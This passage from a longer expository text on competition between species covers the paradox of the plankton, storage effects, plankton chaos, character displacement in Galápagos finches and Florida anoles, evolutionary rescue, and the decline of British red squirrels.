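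Records of where species live have a similar weakness. *Guild Structure in Coral Reef Fishes Does Not Conform to Competitive Exclusion* (2026) reports no strong sign of exclusion in such records, but competing fish can share a site without one driving out the other. Spatial patterns can still supplement experiments. *Integrating experimental and observational approaches facilitates scaling species interactions to biodiversity patterns* (2026) compares the two in plant communities and reports that the traits that best explained which plants grew near each other differed between resource-rich and resource-poor communities, a contrast the experiments did not detect.

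### Where the estimates go wrong

The simplest mistake is to sow too few densities. Suppose the invented experiment had included only plants with no neighbours and plants with 30. An exponential curve would fit the counts for species 1 among its own kind just as exactly, but would put the carrying capacity at about 50 instead of 90. The plots with ten neighbours distinguish the curves, because the exponential curve predicts 63 seeds there and the original one 50. Even so, no plot held close to 90 plants, so the conclusion relies on the curve still holding at three times the highest density sown.

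Coefficients also change with conditions. In 1974 William Neill reported that in laboratory communities of small crustaceans, the coefficients for two species depended on which other species were present. A third species might eat the food that one of them would otherwise fall back on, forcing the pair into closer competition. But in an earlier experiment with four ciliates (single-celled organisms such as *Paramecium*), coefficients measured from pairs of species predicted the full mixture well.

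Climate can also change the predicted outcome of competition, but a real change is hard to tell from noise. Van Dyke, Levine and Kraft grew six annual species under normal and reduced rainfall and reported in *Nature* in 2022 that the predicted outcome changed for 10 of 15 pairs. Two 2024 replies in the same journal disputed how much the data could support.

Terry (2024), in *Uncertain competition coefficients undermine inferences about coexistence*, pointed out that the team had estimated 84 parameters from 1,677 trials, with as few as nine observations for one combination of species. The data clearly supported an effect of drought on the competition coefficients for only one of the six species. Terry then simulated data in which drought had no effect. In 48% of these data sets, the team's method still found that competition had changed significantly more than the plants' capacity to grow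 without competitors.

The data were often consistent with two different outcomes. Terry used the team's own bootstrap to refit the model to many resampled versions of the data and count how often each outcome appeared. For *Uropappus lindleyi* and *Festuca microstachys*, the pair with the nine observations, drought changed a win for *Uropappus* into coexistence in 49% of the samples, and *Uropappus* won under both treatments in 45%. Across the ten pairs whose outcome had reportedly changed, that change appeared in 62% of samples on average.

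Armitage (2024), in *To remain modern the coexistence program requires modern statistical rigour*, refitted the same data with seven curves. Three of them predicted withheld data better than the original curve. With the curve he preferred, only four pairs were more likely than not to change outcome, and the original analysis had scored two of those four as unchanged. Some carrying capacities were up to six times higher than the original estimates, and nobody had grown the plants at densities near either set of estimates. Even with the original curve, the data clearly supported only 9 of the 30 predictions (one prediction per pair per treatment).

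These criticisms show that one season's data were too sparse to predict most of the outcomes with confidence, not that drought leaves competition unchanged. Terry and Armitage (2024), in *Widespread analytical pitfalls in empirical coexistence studies and a checklist*, warn that the approach involves many assumptions and subjective choices despite looking simple. Comparing several curves is a sensible remedy, though choosing the simplest adequate one can also cause problems. Adler and colleagues describe a case in which the simpler model had no term for yearly changes in competition, so it could not represent a way of coexisting that depends on them.

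### Checking predictions against populations

A curve can fit seed counts well and still predict the population wrongly. A 2026 review by Adler and colleagues covers 84 studies that applied modern coexistence theory, which is based on how fast a rare species increases among established competitors. Of the 64 studies that fitted new models, 49 did not check them, 9 checked them against the data used to fit them, and only 6 checked them against independent data. Many of the 84 papers were the reviewers' own.

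Models based on one-year sowing experiments with Californian annuals, using the same data that gave the average ρ of 0.85, predicted exclusion for many pairs that appear to coexist at the site. The experiments may have been too small and short to include whatever lets those species coexist, or the coefficients may be wrong.

Fruit flies allow a proper test because they breed quickly. *An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction* (Terry, 2024) followed 240 small populations of *Drosophila pallidifrons*, a highland species from Australia, for ten generations. The temperature started at 24°C and rose by an average of 0.4°C each generation. Half the populations competed with *Drosophila pandora*, a lowland species that tolerates heat better, and half of each group also had random temperature swings.

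When temperature rose steadily and a competitor was present, the fitted coefficients predicted that *D. pallidifrons* would lose the ability to coexist in about generation 8. On average the flies disappeared in generation 6, at a temperature where the model most strongly favored coexistence. The prediction was off by more than two generations, because a population should take some time to die out after it fails the invasion criterion. However, vials averaged only about 20 females, and chance can eliminate a population that small even when its expected growth rate is positive.

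A direct simulation that included chance came closer, with an average of 6.3 generations, but it predicted that the competitor would make little difference, whereas in the experiment populations under a steady rise lasted about a generation and a half longer without the competitor. Terry had also used the same flies to fit the models and to test them. Refitting without the main test group gave a similar prediction with a wider margin of error. The experiment was controlled, with complete counts and 60 populations per treatment, far more replication than most field studies can achieve.

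## Plankton: many species on few resources

A sample of lake or sea water can contain dozens of species of phytoplankton, the microscopic algae and bacteria that drift near the surface and live by photosynthesis. They all need light, carbon and much the same nutrients. Nitrogen, phosphorus, silicon, iron and perhaps a few trace metals or vitamins can run short, about ten resources at most. If there can be no more species than limiting resources, most of the species in the sample should have disappeared.

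Hutchinson's *The Paradox of the Plankton* (1961) named this puzzle. Hutchinson thought open water offered very few separate niches. Light fades with depth, but turbulence carries the cells up and down, so no species can stay at the depth that suits it best. Nutrient-addition experiments had also shown that natural waters are very short of nutrients in summer, so competition should be severe. He reasoned that at equilibrium one species should displace all the others.

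The theory works well in flasks with few species. Each species has a lowest nutrient concentration, written R*, at which its growth still makes up for its losses. When one nutrient limits every species, the one with the lowest R* should displace the rest, as *High predictability of direct competition between marine diatoms under different temperatures* explains, because it draws the nutrient down below the level the others need. Two scarce nutrients can support two species. Diatoms, which are algae with silica shells, lose to green algae when silicon is scarce and beat them when phosphorus is scarce. When both run short, both groups do well, according to Scientific American's *Who Will Win?*

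### Exclusion against the seasons

Hutchinson's explanation, first proposed in 1941, was that phytoplankton never reach equilibrium because conditions change too soon. He compared the time one species needs to replace another with the time the environment takes to change significantly. In laboratory cultures, one species replaces the other before the environment changes. In birds and mammals, replacement takes so long that the environment changes many times, and each competitor must be able to survive the full range of conditions. Phytoplankton and many insects have generations of days or weeks, and for them the two times are similar. He thought it was no coincidence that the defenders of exclusion were mostly laboratory workers and students of birds and mammals, while its main critics studied insects outdoors.

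A rough estimate shows when this explanation works. Suppose two species share the same water and one grows faster by s per day. The ratio of their numbers changes by a factor of e^(st) in t days, so if they start with equal numbers, the slower species becomes a thousand times rarer than the other in 6.9/s days. For comparison, a population growing at 0.5 per day doubles in about a day and a half.

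| Difference in growth rate, per day | Days until the slower species is a thousand times rarer | Compared with a 90-day season |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | Exclusion is nearly complete long before the season ends |
| 0.05 | 138 | The season ends first |
| 0.005 | 1,380 | About 15 seasons pass first |

For typical phytoplankton, then, the seasons can interrupt exclusion if the growth rates differ by about a tenth or less.

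### Why change alone is not enough

The next season also has to favour the species that was losing. Suppose species 1 gains on species 2 by 0.05 a day in one month and loses ground by 0.03 a day in the next. Species 2 still falls behind by an average of 0.01 a day, so it becomes a thousand times rarer relative to species 1 in 23 months, compared with four and a half if species 1 gained 0.05 a day every month. If the weather halves both growth rates, it halves the difference between them and doubles the time to exclusion. The Abreu group's bacteria also responded to the average of two alternating dilutions.

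If the gains and losses cancel exactly, neither species declines on average. However, nothing brings a species back after an unlucky run of weather.

Hutchinson worried that chance would eliminate species in an unstable community, but he calculated that chance alone acts far too slowly. A species with one cell per litre in the top metre of a lake of one square kilometre has a billion cells. If births and deaths balance on average, its probability of dying out by chance takes more than a million years to reach 1%.

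A constant disadvantage works much faster, and one of 0.01 a day would eliminate those billion cells in under six years. Yet Hutchinson concluded from fossil diatoms in Linsley Pond, Connecticut, that the same common species had lived together for centuries or even millennia. A declining population of a billion cells would last a thousand years only if its average disadvantage were no more than 0.00006 a day, about a ten-thousandth of a typical growth rate. Several species are unlikely to be that closely matched at once. Cells could keep arriving from outside, but Hutchinson doubted that this would produce such a regular record. More likely, something helps each species recover when it becomes rare.

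*The roles of harsh and fluctuating conditions* (1997) similarly argues that species in harsh environments still need niche differences to coexist. Many ecologists had thought, as Savile did about arctic plants, that harshness weakens competition and so lets very similar species live together. But harshness also lowers growth rates directly, which leaves a species less able to withstand whatever competition remains.

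This problem also affects the intermediate disturbance hypothesis, which Joseph Connell made famous. It holds that diversity is highest where disturbances are neither very rare nor very frequent. Jeremy Fox argued in 2013 that ecologists should abandon it. Sheil and Burslem (2013) replied that it needed a more precise definition, though they accepted that some of the proposed mechanisms were invalid.

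### Surviving the bad years

Some species can wait for better conditions. Hutchinson described diatoms of the genus *Melosira* that sink to the bottom when the water is too still to keep them afloat, and probably stop reproducing there. A reserve of surviving cells like this can allow competing species to coexist if they do well in different years. Ecologists call this the storage effect, because a species stores the gains of its good years in long-lived cells, seeds or adults.

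In a hypothetical lake, the bed has room for 1,000 resting cells of two species. Each year a fifth of them die, and young cells compete for the 200 empty places. Two kinds of year alternate. In one, each cell of species 1 produces four times as many young as a cell of species 2. In the other, each cell of species 2 produces three times as many as a cell of species 1. Species 2 is therefore the weaker competitor overall.

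Without storage, all the resting cells would die every year and the young would compete for all 1,000 places. A rare species 2 would then triple in its good year and fall to a quarter in its bad year, so over the two years it would shrink to three quarters of its starting numbers, and it would eventually disappear.

With storage, four fifths of species 2's cells survive each year. The species multiplies by 0.8 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 in its good year and by 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85 in its bad year. When rare, species 2 therefore grows by 19% every two years, and species 1 grows by 39%. Both species pass the invasion criterion, so they coexist, although the climate and the average quality of each species are the same as without storage.

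The number of empty places is fixed, so when a common species has a good year, its many young compete mainly with each other. When a rare species has a good year, its young compete mainly with those of a rival having a bad year. *Community consequences of life-history traits in a variable environment* (Chesson and Huntly, 1988) describes the general form of this link, in which good conditions at one stage of life bring more competition at a later one. Fluctuations then favour coexistence if growth rates are "subadditive", meaning that poor conditions and strong competition together do less harm than the sum of their separate effects. This holds in the example because a species can never lose more than a fifth of its cells in a year. If growth rates are "superadditive", meaning that the combined harm is greater than the sum, the same fluctuations speed up exclusion.

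### Curved responses to a nutrient

Species that do well in the same weather may still coexist if the nutrient supply fluctuates and their growth responds differently to nutrient concentration. Suppose species A grows at a rate of c/(c + 1) a day, where c is the nutrient concentration, so its growth levels off as the nutrient becomes plentiful. Species B grows at 0.6c a day, and its growth does not level off. Both species have a loss rate of 0.25 a day.

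At a constant concentration, A needs 0.33 and B needs 0.42, so A wins. If the concentration is instead 0 half the time and 1 the other half, A grows at 0.5 a day for half the time. This averages 0.25, which only just covers its losses, while B averages 0.30 and increases. A makes poor use of the peaks, so it needs a higher average concentration when the supply fluctuates. If B then becomes common and the fluctuations stop, the concentration settles at 0.42, which is enough for A to increase again.

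Species A and B can coexist this way only if the nutrient fluctuates when A is common and steadies when B is common. In Armstrong and McGehee's 1980 model, the first predator meets this condition by making its prey cycle. About twenty years later, ecologists still had no well-supported example of such coexistence. The mechanism is also harder to apply to phytoplankton, because dissolved nutrients do not reproduce as prey do, and a single species living on one nutrient settles to constant numbers.

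### Competitors that cause their own fluctuations

Huisman and Weissing (1999), in *Biodiversity of plankton by species oscillations and chaos*, showed that phytoplankton can produce the fluctuations themselves if they compete for at least three nutrients. They used a standard model that researchers had already tested in flasks:

dNi/dt = Ni(gi − m)

dRj/dt = D(Sj − Rj) − (the amount of nutrient j that all the species take up)

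Here Ni is the population size of species i, gi its growth rate and m its loss rate. Rj is the concentration of nutrient j, Sj its concentration in the incoming water and D the rate at which water flows through. The growth rate depends only on the nutrient that is scarcest relative to the species' needs.

For population sizes to stay constant, every species must have gi equal to m. Each species therefore adds one condition on the nutrient concentrations, and three concentrations cannot satisfy more than three conditions, barring exact ties. With one or two nutrients, the model always settles to constant population sizes, but with three it may never settle. The table, calculated here from the paper's settings for one simulation, shows why.

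| | R* for nutrient 1 | R* for nutrient 2 | R* for nutrient 3 | Nutrient it takes up most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Species 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Species 3 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 2 |

When species 1 dominates, it draws nutrient 3 down to 0.25, the least it can live on. Species 2 needs only 0.08 of that nutrient, so it invades and takes over. It then draws nutrient 1 down to 0.25, which is too little for species 1 but plenty for species 3. Species 3 depletes nutrient 2, which lets species 1 return. The three species keep replacing each other even though the supply of nutrients never changes.

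Huisman and Weissing then added more species. Nine persisted on three nutrients in one simulation. In another, six persisted with oscillations so small that field measurements would probably miss them. With five nutrients, many simulations became chaotic, meaning that the pattern never repeated and runs with almost identical starting numbers gradually lost all similarity, though the total mass of phytoplankton hardly changed. Twelve species lasted on five nutrients for more than 250,000 simulated days, nearly 700 years.

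Huisman and Weissing concluded that the paradox was "essentially solved", which goes too far, because the outcome depends on the nutrient requirements they chose for the species. In the five-species simulation, they varied the concentration of nutrient 4 at which species 1 grows at half its maximum rate. Below 0.2, species 1 excluded all the others. Between 0.24 and 0.35 there was chaos, and above 0.4 the species coexisted with mild oscillations or none. In general, chaos required each species to be an intermediate competitor for the nutrients that limited it most. Huisman and Weissing thought this plausible for real plankton but did not measure it.

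### Six years in a container of Baltic water

In *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community* (2008), Benincà, Huisman and colleagues looked for chaos in living plankton. Reinhard Heerkloss's laboratory had kept 90 litres of Baltic seawater, with a layer of sediment, in a plastic cylinder for more than eight years. The temperature stayed at about 20°C, and the light followed the same daily cycle. The researchers counted the organisms twice a week and sorted them into ten groups, including three of phytoplankton, several kinds of grazer, bacteria and a predator of the smaller grazers. The analysis covered 2,319 days, or hundreds to thousands of generations for most species.

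Despite the constant conditions, the populations rose and fell by factors of hundreds or more. The three phytoplankton groups peaked at different times, which suggests competition. Several groups also had cycles of about 30 days, as models of phytoplankton and their grazers predict.

To test for chaos, the team measured how fast similar states of the community moved apart. This rate, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive in a chaotic system and negative in one that returns to a steady state or a regular cycle. It averaged 0.057 per day and was nearly the same for all nine groups and nutrients the team could analyse. At that rate, a small difference doubles about every 12 days. Random disturbances can also drive similar states apart, so the team also calculated the exponent from a model fitted to the data, which gave 0.04 with a lower confidence bound of 0.03.

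Forecasts a few days ahead explained 70% to 90% of the variation for most groups, but they lost most of their accuracy after 15 to 30 days, or roughly 5 to 15 plankton generations. More frequent counts would not extend this range by much, because with an exponent of 0.057, halving the initial error adds only 12 days.

This experiment is good evidence that a plankton community can fluctuate for years without any change in the weather. It is weaker evidence that competition maintains diversity. There was only one container, and counts of whole groups do not show how many competing species survived within each. The food web also included grazers, which can cause fluctuations themselves. According to a University of Amsterdam (2009) announcement, Benincà and Huisman found in a follow-up that two predator–prey pairs can cycle out of step, with the two predators increasing alternately.

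### Grazers, viruses and patches

Grazers can also help phytoplankton coexist. Hutchinson and MacArthur worked out that two competitors can sometimes persist together if a predator limits one but not the other. A virus that infects a single species could have a similar effect. It spreads most easily when its host is common, so it holds back dominant species more than rare ones.

Patchiness helps species coexist if different species compete best in different places. Hutchinson thought open water was too well mixed for this, but he suspected that many lake species have niches on the bottom near the shore and are in the plankton only temporarily. If so, much of the paradox would disappear in lakes, though not in the ocean.

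He also pointed out that some algae need vitamins that others release. An efficient species that needs a vitamin cannot eliminate the less efficient one that makes it. *Cross-feeding yields high-dimensional chaos and coexistence of species beyond exclusion principle* (2026) extends the idea to microbes that feed on each other's leaked chemicals, each of which counts as another resource. Even one resource may provide two niches, since *Competitive exclusion and coexistence in a model with age-structured resource* (Girel and Richard, 2026) proves that two populations can coexist stably on one resource if they use different ages of it, as when one predator eats young prey and another eats adults.

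Hutchinson doubted that vitamins and predators could explain how tens of plankton species live together. He concluded that the open-ocean community never reaches equilibrium.

### Whether such sparse cells compete at all

A different objection to the paradox is that plankton cells hardly compete for nutrients. Each cell depletes the nutrients only in a thin layer of water around itself. Edward Hulburt estimated that these layers would mostly overlap only above about 100 million cells per litre. Outside two shallow estuaries, he found concentrations at least a hundred times lower almost everywhere. *Phytoplankton community structuring in the absence of resource-based competitive exclusion* describes his work and how Siegel (1998) extended it to cells of all sizes.

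Behrenfeld, O'Malley and colleagues (2021), in *Phytoplankton biodiversity and the inverted paradox*, reversed the question and asked why there are only tens of thousands of phytoplankton species, when land plants number in the hundreds of thousands. They reasoned that if the cells barely compete, only chance removes species, and in a patch of ocean a kilometre wide and a metre deep, chance would need at least 100,000 years to have much effect.

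Ward (2024), in *How phytoplankton compete for nutrients despite vast intercellular separation*, gave a convincing reply. Cells of *Prochlorococcus*, a tiny and very abundant photosynthetic bacterium, are about 400 cell diameters apart even where they are most crowded. But nutrients diffuse quickly over such small distances. The time that a population needs to halve the concentration is

ln 2/(4πRκP)

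where R is the cell radius, κ is how fast the nutrient diffuses and P is the number of cells per cubic metre. For *Prochlorococcus* at 100 billion cells per cubic metre this gives 22 minutes. Real cells take up nutrients more slowly, but the calculation shows that distance is no obstacle. Exploitative competition requires only that the cells draw on the same supply, and mixing spreads the depletion to all of them.

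Behrenfeld and colleagues' own explanation for the limited number of species also involves a kind of exclusion. In their simulation, 200 species start with equal numbers and divide 0.6 to 1 times a day. Grazers kill cells at random, and the survivors restore the population to 10,000. The slower-dividing species gradually disappear, leaving species that divide at nearly the same rate. Since grazing keeps pace with the growth of the whole community, a species that divides faster raises the losses of all the others. Ecologists call this apparent competition, and in the competition equations it would add to α12 and α21, as competition for a shared nutrient does.

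## Finches and lizards: competitors that change their niche

Plankton cells all need much the same nutrients and can't easily switch to others, but a bird or lizard facing a stronger competitor may be able to eat something else or live somewhere else. Individuals can switch at once by changing their behaviour, and populations can switch over generations by evolving. Either way, the competition coefficients, which are constants in the equations, become smaller, and a species that was disappearing may then meet the invasion criterion.

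### How far apart two niches must be

MacArthur and Levins's overlap formula, which estimates competition from shared food, gives the size of the shift a species needs. Suppose two finch species eat seeds of different sizes, and a graph of how much each species eats of every size is a bell curve. Both curves have the same width w (their standard deviation), and their centres are a distance d apart. For these curves the formula becomes

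α = exp(−d²/4w²)

Because the widths are equal, α12 and α21 both equal this value. It is 1 when the curves coincide, 0.78 when d = w and 0.37 when d = 2w.

Now let species 1 have a carrying capacity of 150 and species 2 one of 100. At d = w, species 2 would need a carrying capacity above 0.78 × 150, or 117, to invade, so it disappears. At d = 2w it needs only 55, and the two settle at about 131 and 52. In general, the weaker species persists if

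d > 2w√(ln(K1/K2))

which is about 1.27w when one carrying capacity is 1.5 times the other. A species that starts at d = w therefore has to move its diet by a little over a quarter of w.

Two species with equal carrying capacities can coexist if they differ at all, but a third can live between them only if they are far enough apart. Suppose all three have the same K, and the middle species is a distance d from each neighbour, with a competition coefficient of α. The neighbours are 2d apart, so their coefficient with each other is α⁴, and each settles at K/(1 + α⁴) before the third arrives. The middle species competes with both, so it can increase only if 2α is less than 1 + α⁴. This requires α below 0.54, or equivalently d above 1.56w. MacArthur and Levins called this limiting similarity. Theorists no longer expect one limit to hold everywhere, because it changes with the carrying capacities,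 the shapes of the curves and the number of resources.

### Daphne Major, 1982 to 2005

The medium ground finch (*Geospiza fortis*) lives on Daphne Major, a Galápagos island with an area of a third of a square kilometre. It weighs about 18 g and eats mostly small seeds. In late 1982, two females and three males of the large ground finch (*Geospiza magnirostris*), which weighs about 30 g, settled there and bred. *Evolution of Character Displacement in Darwin's Finches* (Grant and Grant, 2006) describes what followed.

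The large finch lives mainly on the seeds of *Tribulus cistoides*, which grow inside hard woody cases. Medium finches with large beaks can also open the cases but take three times as long on average, and medium finches with the smallest beaks never try. The large finches compete both by driving medium finches off the plants and by eating the seeds first.

For twenty years there were too few large finches to do much harm to the medium ones. The number of large finches peaked at about 354 in 2003. Then hardly any rain fell for two years, and neither species bred. Between the start of 2004 and the start of 2005, the large finches fell from about 150 to 13 and the medium finches from about 235 to 83, and every dead bird the Grants examined had an empty stomach.

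Among the medium finches, those with large beaks were the most likely to die. In a drought in 1977, when large finches visited the island but did not live there, it had instead been those with small beaks. The table gives the strength of selection as the average beak size of the survivors minus the average before the deaths, in standard deviations.

| | 1977 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain in the year | 24 mm | 25 mm |
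| Large ground finches | 2 to 14 visitors | About 150 residents |
| Selection on beak size, males | +0.80 | −1.02 |
| Selection on beak size, females | +0.74 | −0.92 |

In 1977 the finches' survival depended largely on whether they could open *Tribulus* cases. By 2004 they had used up most of the *Tribulus* seeds. The Grants watched at least 90 large finches search for *Tribulus* for 200 to 300 seconds each, and none got seeds from more than two cases. In the 1970s, birds had fed on 9 to 22 cases in the same time.

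Beak size is highly heritable. Multiplying its heritability by the strength of selection predicts that the next generation's beaks should be 0.66 to 1.00 standard deviations smaller. They were 0.70 smaller, the largest evolutionary change in 33 years of study. *A beak size locus in Darwin's finches facilitated character displacement* (2016) traces part of the change to a stretch of DNA containing the gene HMGA2. Birds with the large-beak version were at a severe disadvantage (selection coefficient 0.59).

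The contrast between the droughts is good evidence that the large finch caused the shift, though it comes from two droughts on one island. The Grants did not measure the seed supply and called for replicated experiments. Selection had also favoured small beaks, though more weakly, after the heavy rains of 1982–83, when large finches were still rare and most of the seeds were small. No unusual rains came just before 2004, so heavy rain doesn't explain the shift in the later drought.

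It is less clear whether the shift saved the medium finch from exclusion. The large finch came much closer to disappearing, and deaths among large finches had no detectable connection with beak size.

The Grants' diet records also show how the overlap formula can mislead. With seeds sorted into small, medium and large, the large finch's α on the medium finch is 0.30 in 1989 and 0.18 in 2004. Doubling both, because a large finch eats about twice as much, gives 0.59 and 0.37. The formula therefore suggests that competition had eased by 2004, when it was actually most severe. The overlap fell because so little *Tribulus* remained that medium finches were eating half as much of it as before.

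### What counts as proof

In 1956 the biologists William Brown and Edward Wilson coined the term "character displacement" for the process in which competition causes species to evolve greater differences. Many pairs of species differ more where they live together than where they live apart, but other causes can produce the same pattern, so biologists usually apply six criteria to decide whether competition is responsible.

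1. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the pattern.
2. The difference is at least partly genetic.
3. The populations changed where they are. If only species that already differed could settle together, the pattern would need no evolution.
4. The trait affects which resources the animals use.
5. Places with and without the competitor are otherwise alike.
6. There is independent evidence that the species compete.

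Stuart and Losos (2013), in *Ecological character displacement*, reviewed 144 cases of such displacement and found only nine strong ones, in which researchers had ruled out the alternative explanations. They suggested that biologists observe the change as it happens in field experiments.

### Lizards that moved up the trees

Yoel Stuart was by then working on such a case in Florida. The green anole (*Anolis carolinensis*) is the only anole lizard native to the southeastern United States, but the brown anole (*Anolis sagrei*) arrived from Cuba in the 1940s. Both species eat insects and other arthropods, and both like the ground and lower tree trunks. In Mosquito Lagoon, on the Atlantic coast, engineers had created dozens of small islands by dumping mud from a shipping channel, and green anoles had colonized them.

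Stuart, Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *Rapid evolution of a native species following invasion by a congener*, report two studies there. In 1995 Todd Campbell paired six islands by size and tossed a coin to decide which of each pair would receive brown anoles. He released 40 on each chosen island, and 40 more on the largest. By August, three months later, the green anoles on the chosen islands were perching higher than those on the other three, and they still were in 1998.

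Stuart went back in 2010 to see whether the lizards had evolved. According to Eco-Evo-Evo-Eco's *An invasive species drives rapid evolution in a native* (2014), he had hoped to compare the same six islands, but brown anoles had reached the control islands on their own. He instead compared six invaded islands with five that brown anoles had not reached. On the invaded islands, the green anoles perched higher and had larger toepads with more lamellae, the clinging scales that help a lizard grip thin, smooth branches. Over about 20 generations, the two groups had diverged by roughly 1.8 standard deviations in toepad area (0.091 per generation) and 1.5 in lamella number (0.077 per generation).

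The team then tested the other explanations. They hatched eggs from four invaded and four uninvaded islands and raised the young in identical conditions. The difference in toepads remained, so it is probably genetic, although some influence from the mothers is possible. DNA from 379 lizards indicated that the islands' populations were largely independent, so larger toepads had evolved many times. Tree height and plant diversity did not differ between the two groups of islands. Campbell had released brown anoles on ten islands and they established themselves on all of them, so it is unlikely that the species can settle only where green anoles already live high up. If chance had decided which five islands escaped invasion, the probability that they would be the five with the lowest-perching green anoles is 1 in 462.

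The sixth criterion is the least secure. The two species overlap in food and space, and they fight, but adult male brown anoles also eat green hatchlings. Predation could therefore drive green anoles up the trees, instead of or alongside competition.

*Character Displacement in the Midst of Substantial Background Evolution* (Kamath, Herrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports a resurvey of some of the islands nine years later, which weakened the toepad result. Brown anoles had become established on one more island, and the green anoles there now perched higher and had larger toepads. But toepads had changed about as much on six islands where the mix of species had stayed the same, so something else must be affecting them too. The evidence on perch height held up better, because green anoles perched higher where brown anoles were denser, as expected if brown anoles cause the shift.

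None of the six criteria requires evidence that divergence allows the species to coexist. In *Moving character displacement beyond characters*, Germain and colleagues (2018) proposed experiments that would meet all six and also measure how divergence affects the outcome of competition. Nobody has shown that green anoles would have disappeared from the Florida islands if they had stayed on low perches.

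### When the shift comes too late

A losing species has to adapt before its numbers reach zero. Biologists call survival through such adaptation evolutionary rescue. In *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, Orr and Unckless (2014) describe a U-shaped curve in which the population falls until better-adapted individuals are common enough for it to grow again.

The overlap formula gives a rough idea of how fast a diet must shift to prevent exclusion. Suppose species 1 is at its carrying capacity of 15,000, while species 2 has a carrying capacity of 10,000 but only 100 individuals left. The distance d between their diets is initially w. Species 2 has a growth rate of 1 per generation, so without competition it would multiply by 2.7 each generation. With competition, it shrinks by about 15% per generation, and at that rate it would be down to one individual after 27 generations. If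 its diet moves steadily away from its rival's, the decline slows, then stops when d reaches 1.27w.

| Shift in diet per generation | Generations until the decline stops | Lowest number reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02w | 14 | About 30 |
| 0.01w | 27 | About 10 |
| 0.005w | 55 | About 1 |

Chance would probably finish off the population in the last row and might well finish off the one above it.

Real populations may not evolve at a steady rate, because rapid evolution usually involves many deaths. During a drought, the medium ground finch's beaks changed by 0.70 standard deviations in one generation, but nearly two thirds of the birds disappeared. The same rate of loss would have reduced a population of 20 to about seven. Small populations also have less genetic variation for selection to act on. In the simulations of *How density dependence, genetic erosion and the extinction vortex impact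 evolutionary rescue*, crowding made populations fall faster and stay small for longer. As they shrank, they lost genetic variation and adapted more slowly, which often led to further decline and extinction. A decline can also change the pace of evolution by altering generation time. *Demographic feedbacks during evolutionary rescue can slow or speed adaptive evolution* (Draghi, McGlothlin and Kindsvater, 2024) shows that generation time may lengthen or shorten, depending on whether crowding and the new stress act mainly on births or on deaths.

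A competitor can slow the losing species' adaptation by keeping its numbers down or by already occupying the niche it would move into. A competitor can also push a species towards a niche that suits it better, and *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* cites an argument that both effects occurred in the Daphne finches. Large populations, frequent immigrants and mild stress improve the odds that a declining species will adapt in time to avoid extinction, according to *Compensatory adaptation and diversification subsequent to evolutionary rescue*. A refuge that the rival rarely enters also helps, like the ones some red squirrels have in Britain.

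Competitors that can change their niche without new genes are less likely to be excluded before they adapt. Campbell's green anoles moved up the trees within three months, long before their toepads could have evolved. *Phenotypic plasticity promotes species coexistence* (2022) reports an experiment in which two aquatic plants changed their traits in response to each other and so could coexist, though the theory predicted that one would exclude the other without those changes.

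### When evolution favours the winner

Natural selection may make a species better at taking the resource it shares with a competitor, rather than moving the two apart. This raises its carrying capacity relative to its rival's. If the stronger species in the earlier example evolved from 1.5 times the other's carrying capacity to twice, the weaker one would need a distance of 1.67w instead of 1.27w to persist, so a pair that had coexisted at 1.5w no longer could. Something similar may have ended the long coexistence of Mitchell and Arthur's fruit flies.

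Phytoplankton seem prone to this, because a cell that needs nitrogen cannot use another nutrient instead. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics between multiple competitors reduce phytoplankton coexistence* reports an experiment in which some populations evolved alone and others with several competitors. The researchers then assembled separate communities from the two groups. The alga *Amphidinium* dominated both communities, but its lead was greater among the populations that had evolved with competitors. Competition had widened the gap in competitive ability without separating the niches.

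Rescuing one species can also endanger another. Greenrod, Cazares and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid adaptation accelerates competitive suppression in a parasite community*, grew two viruses on the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* at 42°C. One virus, φLUZ19, grows well at that temperature. The other, φ14-1, did not grow at all from a starting density of 10,000 per millilitre. From about ten million per millilitre it survived in all six replicate populations, probably because so large a population already contained a few heat-tolerant mutants. (It may also simply infect bacteria better when it is common.)

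In mixed cultures φ14-1 began far behind φLUZ19. Every eight hours the team moved the viruses to fresh bacteria that had not evolved, and by the fifth transfer φ14-1 had taken a lasting lead. φLUZ19 fell to a lower density and accumulated fewer mutations than it did alone, which may leave it less able to respond to the next change, but it was still present after 15 transfers. The two viruses attach to different structures on the bacterial surface, so φLUZ19 may have been able to infect some bacteria that φ14-1 could not.

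A species can lose the ability to coexist with a competitor while evolving without it. In *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability*, populations of the bacterium *L. plantarum* that had evolved alone could no longer form a stable community with their former partner. According to *Evolution in Response to an Abiotic Stress Shapes Species Coexistence*, heat, drought or any other stress may change the traits that affect competition before two species meet.

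## Red and grey squirrels in Britain

In Britain, red squirrels (*Sciurus vulgaris*) have had 150 years to adapt to the grey squirrel (*Sciurus carolinensis*), a stronger competitor that people brought over from North America, but they have mostly lost the competition.

### The spread since 1876

The first known release of greys was a pair in Cheshire in 1876, and people kept releasing them for several decades. According to Wildlife Online, Scotland's first recorded release was another pair, at Finnart on Loch Long in 1892. By 1915 greys had reached the far side of Loch Lomond, and within 25 years of the Finnart release they occupied nearly 800 square kilometres of Scotland.

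People helped grey squirrels spread across Britain. According to Discover Wildlife's *Grey squirrel spread is our fault*, Britain's greys are a patchwork of rather inbred local populations. Aberdeen's are most closely related to those of Hampshire, at the other end of the country, and others descend from animals the 11th Duke of Bedford gave as presents.

Red squirrels lived in more than 80% of the United Kingdom in 1945, but they now live in less than 20%. The British government's *Grey squirrel policy statement* (2026) puts the number of grey squirrels in Great Britain at 2.7 million and the number of reds in England at 38,900. ShootingUK's *Grey squirrels* (2026) gives 287,000 reds, which matches a 2018 estimate for the whole of Great Britain. On those figures, greys outnumber reds by about nine to one. Most of the reds are in Scotland. In England they live in the north, on the Isle of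 Wight and on islands in Poole Harbour, and the largest Welsh population is on Anglesey.

Researchers were slow to blame grey squirrels for the decline of red squirrels. Bell's *Mathematical Models Assessing the Importance of Disease on Ecological Invasions* (2010) notes that in 1932 the zoologist A. D. Middleton discounted greys as the cause. *The spatial spread of the grey squirrel in Britain* (1991) lists the three explanations then under consideration: competition, diseases brought by greys, and environmental changes that would have harmed reds anyway.

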